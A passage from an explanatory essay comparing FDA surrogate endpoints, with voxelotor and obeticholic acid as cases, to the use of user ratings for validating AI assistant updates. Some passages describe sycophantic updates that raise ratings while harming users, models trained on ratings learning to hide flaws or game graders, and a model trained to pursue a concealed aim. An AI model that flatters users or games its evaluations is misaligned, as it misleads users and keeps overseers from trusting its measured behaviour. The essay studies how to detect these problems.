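Enforcement had already begun to tighten. The FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since then, mostly by asking the company to withdraw voluntarily. The average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to the date of approval, part of the fall is because the later average doesn't yet include slow withdrawals.

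### Voxelotor for sickle cell disease

People with sickle cell disease have an abnormal form of hemoglobin that clumps and bends their red blood cells into a sickle shape. The cells break down early, causing anemia, and block small blood vessels, causing attacks of severe pain. Voxelotor makes hemoglobin bind oxygen more tightly, which prevents the clumping.

The FDA granted it accelerated approval in November 2019, and the European Union authorized it in February 2022. The surrogate was a rise in hemoglobin of more than 1 g/dL after 24 weeks. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2025), 46 of 90 patients on the higher dose in the main trial reached that level (51.1%), compared with 6 of 92 on placebo (6.5%). Deaths and pain crises were no more common with the drug.

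The confirmatory trial enrolled 236 children at risk of stroke, most of them in Nigeria. Its main endpoint was another surrogate, the speed of blood flow in the brain's arteries, which is high in children likely to have a stroke. Voxelotor met this endpoint, but eight children taking it died, compared with two on placebo. Children on voxelotor also had about 1.1 pain crises a year, compared with 0.5 or 0.6 on placebo (the report gives both figures). With groups of about equal size, chance alone would produce a gap in deaths this large roughly one time in ten, but the difference in crises is much harder to attribute to chance.

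In a second trial, of patients with leg ulcers, 11 people died after taking voxelotor and none died on placebo. Ten of those deaths occurred after the placebo-controlled stage, so the difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. But during that stage, 44.4% of patients on voxelotor had a sickle cell crisis, compared with 25.6% on placebo.

Pfizer, which by then owned the drug, withdrew it worldwide on September 25, 2024, nearly five years after the first approval. SCDAA's *MARAC Statement* (2024), from a patient association's medical committee, quotes the company's reason, an imbalance in pain crises and deaths. In October 2025 the European Medicines Agency recommended keeping the authorization suspended. Its experts could not establish why the drug did harm. They considered infections, poor care during emergencies and the possibility that hemoglobin that holds oxygen more tightly releases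 less of it to the tissues. If the last explanation is right, a higher hemoglobin reading would overstate the benefit to the patient.

Two US registries also followed patients in ordinary care. Pain crises fell from 4.78 a year before voxelotor to 3.15 afterwards in one registry, and rose slightly from 1.33 to 1.54 in the other. Neither result is strong evidence about the drug's effect, because patients may start a new drug after an unusually bad period and would then tend to improve anyway.

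### Obeticholic acid for liver disease

In primary biliary cholangitis, the immune system slowly destroys the small bile ducts in the liver. The FDA granted obeticholic acid accelerated approval for this disease in May 2016, mainly because the drug lowered alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when bile can't drain. In a trial of 216 patients, about 46% of those taking the drug reached the target for alkaline phosphatase and a second blood test, compared with 10% of those on placebo.

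The confirmatory trial counted deaths, liver transplants and signs of liver failure in 334 patients. Kowdley and colleagues reported in 2024 that 28.6% of patients on the drug and 28.9% on placebo had one of these events (hazard ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.51). But some patients in the placebo group had guessed what they were taking and switched to the drug, which was by then on sale, and this would have hidden part of any benefit. The researchers also compared the treated patients with similar untreated people in medical records, and found a much lower risk with the drug (hazard ratio 0.39, 0.22 to 0.69).

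That second comparison was not randomized, and an FDA advisory committee did not accept the evidence as proof of benefit. In 2024 the agency refused full approval but left the drug on the market while it considered more data. In its review of patients without cirrhosis, 7 of 81 on the drug had needed a liver transplant, compared with 1 of 68 on placebo. In 2025 the FDA halted further trials and asked the manufacturer, Intercept, to withdraw the drug. Intercept did so that September.

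The drug was on sale for nine years, and the trial meant to settle the question never gave a clear answer. The trial had started before the approval, so requiring one to be under way by then would not have been enough. An AI company would face the same difficulty if people in its comparison group could switch to the new version.

### The case for not waiting

The harm done by voxelotor should be weighed against the benefits of accelerated approval. It also brought patients the early HIV drugs and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukemia. Merck estimates that patients got its cancer drug pembrolizumab about three years sooner as a result. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

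The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) adds that shorter trials attract investment. It cites a study of cancer research in which 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on short-term surrogates, compared with 53% for solid tumors. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment, though other differences between the diseases may explain part of that gap.

The essay's main complaint is that regulators apply rigor in the wrong place. A project to qualify bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials began in 2013 and succeeded only on December 19, 2025, although researchers already had decades of trial data. Meanwhile, older surrogates stay in use with little review. In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the FDA re-examine its listed surrogates every year and retire those that fail. It also warns that companies have little reason to pay for a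 study that might discredit a measure they depend on.

The Institute for Progress supports the use of surrogates but criticizes the 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which was based on the drug's ability to reduce amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. It objects because several large trials had already found that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow the disease. Using a surrogate provisionally makes sense while the evidence is incomplete, but not after trials have shown that the surrogate is unreliable.

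On the FDA's scale, user ratings are probably "reasonably likely" to predict benefit for updates that fix errors users can see. For most other updates, they are candidate surrogate endpoints. For updates that make an assistant more agreeable, they are closer to amyloid, because experiments have already found both higher ratings and worse effects on users.

### How to validate user ratings

Suppose a company wants to know whether ratings can stand in for the accuracy of what users believe after asking about their health. It has to define the class of updates, such as edits to the assistant's standing instructions, before it looks at any results. Schultzberg suggests checking the definition by fitting a separate line for each type of edit to see whether the slopes agree, and by using a line fitted to some of the updates to predict the effects of the rest.

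These checks may not reveal a mixture that nobody suspected. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a hidden fifth of the changes followed a different relationship from the rest. The estimated R² was 0.34, very close to the true value of 0.33, but 26% of the launches failed to help users under a rule that was supposed to allow at most 10%.

The company then chooses one outcome and writes down how and when to measure it. The outcome could be the user's score on a short quiz, four weeks later, about the question they had asked. If the company chose after seeing the data, it could pick whichever outcome happened to agree with the ratings.

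Next, it measures the effect on both ratings and quiz scores for many updates, including some that users disliked. From these pairs it estimates the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest rise in ratings that predicts a benefit. Schultzberg simulated companies that wanted at most 5% of their launches to be useless or harmful. Of the companies with records of 100 past changes, 20% exceeded that limit, compared with 13% of those with 200 changes and 6% of those with 400. The average company stayed well below the limit, but no company can tell from its own records whether it has exceeded it.

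To learn about slower effects, the company keeps a random group of users on the old version for months after each important launch. It has to choose the group before the launch, for the same reason the FDA wants trials under way before approval. The group can be a tiny share of users, since one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users is about 120,000 people. The company would have to fix any dangerous fault in the old version, which makes the comparison less clean.

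The company should also collect delayed ratings from a random sample of users. If the new version scores higher on immediate ratings but lower on delayed ones, the company has learned that immediate ratings are misleading for that kind of update. Even if the new version scores higher on both, users may have missed something, so delayed ratings can't replace the quiz.

Finally, the company can test which flaws ratings detect by building versions with known flaws and seeing whether their ratings drop. It might train an assistant to agree with false statements about medicines, or to leave out side effects, and compare it with an otherwise identical one. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used this idea in 2025 to test whether people could find hidden faults. They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, and three of the four teams they asked to investigate it found out what was wrong.

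Ordinary users are the wrong subjects for this test. If a flaw lowered the share of thumbs up from 60% to 58%, the company would need about 9,500 rated answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If only one answer in 1,000 gets a rating, as with Meta's Love Reactions, the company would have to give the public about 9.5 million answers from a model it knows is faulty. The test would be far smaller and safer with paid volunteers who rate every answer and are told afterwards which answers were wrong, though they may judge answers differently from people with a real problem.

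For one flaw, siding with users in their personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues have in effect already run this test, and ratings went up.

### Why a random share of launches still needs a full test

Once a company has its threshold, it may launch every update that clears it, drop those whose ratings fall far enough, and measure the outcome only for updates in between. Schultzberg points out that the company then has no outcome data for the updates it launched because of the measure. His example is the customer-support assistant with its offline test, but the same thing happens if the company uses ratings to decide what to launch.

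In that example, the company runs A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.0 and +2.9 points offline. If changes above 2.9 points stop helping customers, the A/B test results may not change. Schultzberg proves that results from the middle range are compatible with any failure rate among launches above 2.9 points, from 0 to 100%. Doctors who prescribed encainide because it suppressed extra heartbeats similarly had no comparison group until CAST provided one.

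He also simulated a case in which, from a certain point on, further gains on the offline test made customers worse off, as might happen if developers had learned to please the graders. The company considered 150 changes in each period and launched about 19 of them. The share of launches that did harm rose to 31%, about three times the promised maximum. An alarm based on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulated runs.

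The remedy is to measure the outcome anyway for a random sample of launches. When the simulated company did this for 40% of its launches, the alarm went off in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the breakdown. Harmful launches after the breakdown fell from 59 to 23 per run. These audits don't have to delay launches, because the company can release the update to nearly everyone and keep a small group on the old version.

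The audited launches have to be a random sample because staff would otherwise tend to choose the ones they already doubted. A company that often launches on ratings alone soon collects enough results by auditing a small share of those launches, while one that rarely does so has to audit most of them and saves little.

### Fast releases, new generations and models that adapt

An AI company that updates its assistant every four weeks will have released six more versions before it knows a six-month outcome for the first. The result comes too late to help the users of that version, but it can still improve the next decision by teaching the company about that class of updates. A harder problem is that comparison with a group left on the old version for six months shows only the combined effect of all the updates the group missed. To measure the effects separately, the company would need a new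 comparison group for each update it wants to study.

A new generation of models may also make the old results irrelevant, just as a surrogate may fail for a new class of drug. The company can check by using the old line to predict the effects of the first few updates to the new model. Until those predictions prove accurate, it should treat ratings as a candidate surrogate again and measure the outcome of every update. If generations change too quickly for the company to collect enough results, it can't validate ratings for that use. The FDA's draft position on drugs seems right here too, because a promise to confirm later gives little assurance when nobody could carry it out.

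The hardest objection to answer is that a model may adjust to how researchers measure it, whereas a drug doesn't. Companies select drugs that move a surrogate, but the molecule stays the same afterwards. Training on ratings keeps changing a model in whatever way raises the ratings.

This weakens the test with planted flaws. Suppose a model could develop any of 100 flaws, and ratings can detect 90 of them. A company that planted flaws at random would find that ratings detect nine out of ten. But training the model on ratings would tend to remove those 90 flaws and leave the ten that ratings can't detect. A better test would use flaws that arose while researchers trained a model hard for high ratings. The company should also keep at least one measure of the outcome out of training, so that the model doesn't learn to satisfy it.

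### What developers said in 2026

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering article Anthropic published in January 2026, describes user feedback such as a thumbs-down as sparse and self-selected, but useful for revealing problems that developers had not anticipated. It recommends combining feedback with automated tests, A/B tests, monitoring of live use, transcript review and systematic studies with human judges. The article advises people who build AI agents and does not set a rule for releasing Anthropic's own models.

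When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its announcement cited tests for deception, sycophancy, encouragement of users' delusions and cooperation with misuse, along with new tests related to users' well-being. Such tests could catch a flattering update that users like, which the checks on GPT-4o failed to do in 2025. But they examine how a model behaves, mostly in staged conversations, so a company would still need comparison groups to find out how its users are doing weeks or months later.

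Some developers have started to record paired effects. Schultzberg cites a 2026 paper by Gupta and colleagues, who compared changes in an AI grader's scores with changes in business results across the versions of customer-support assistants they had deployed. A company with such records could also measure users' interests in the same experiments, for example by checking whether the advice turned out to be correct.
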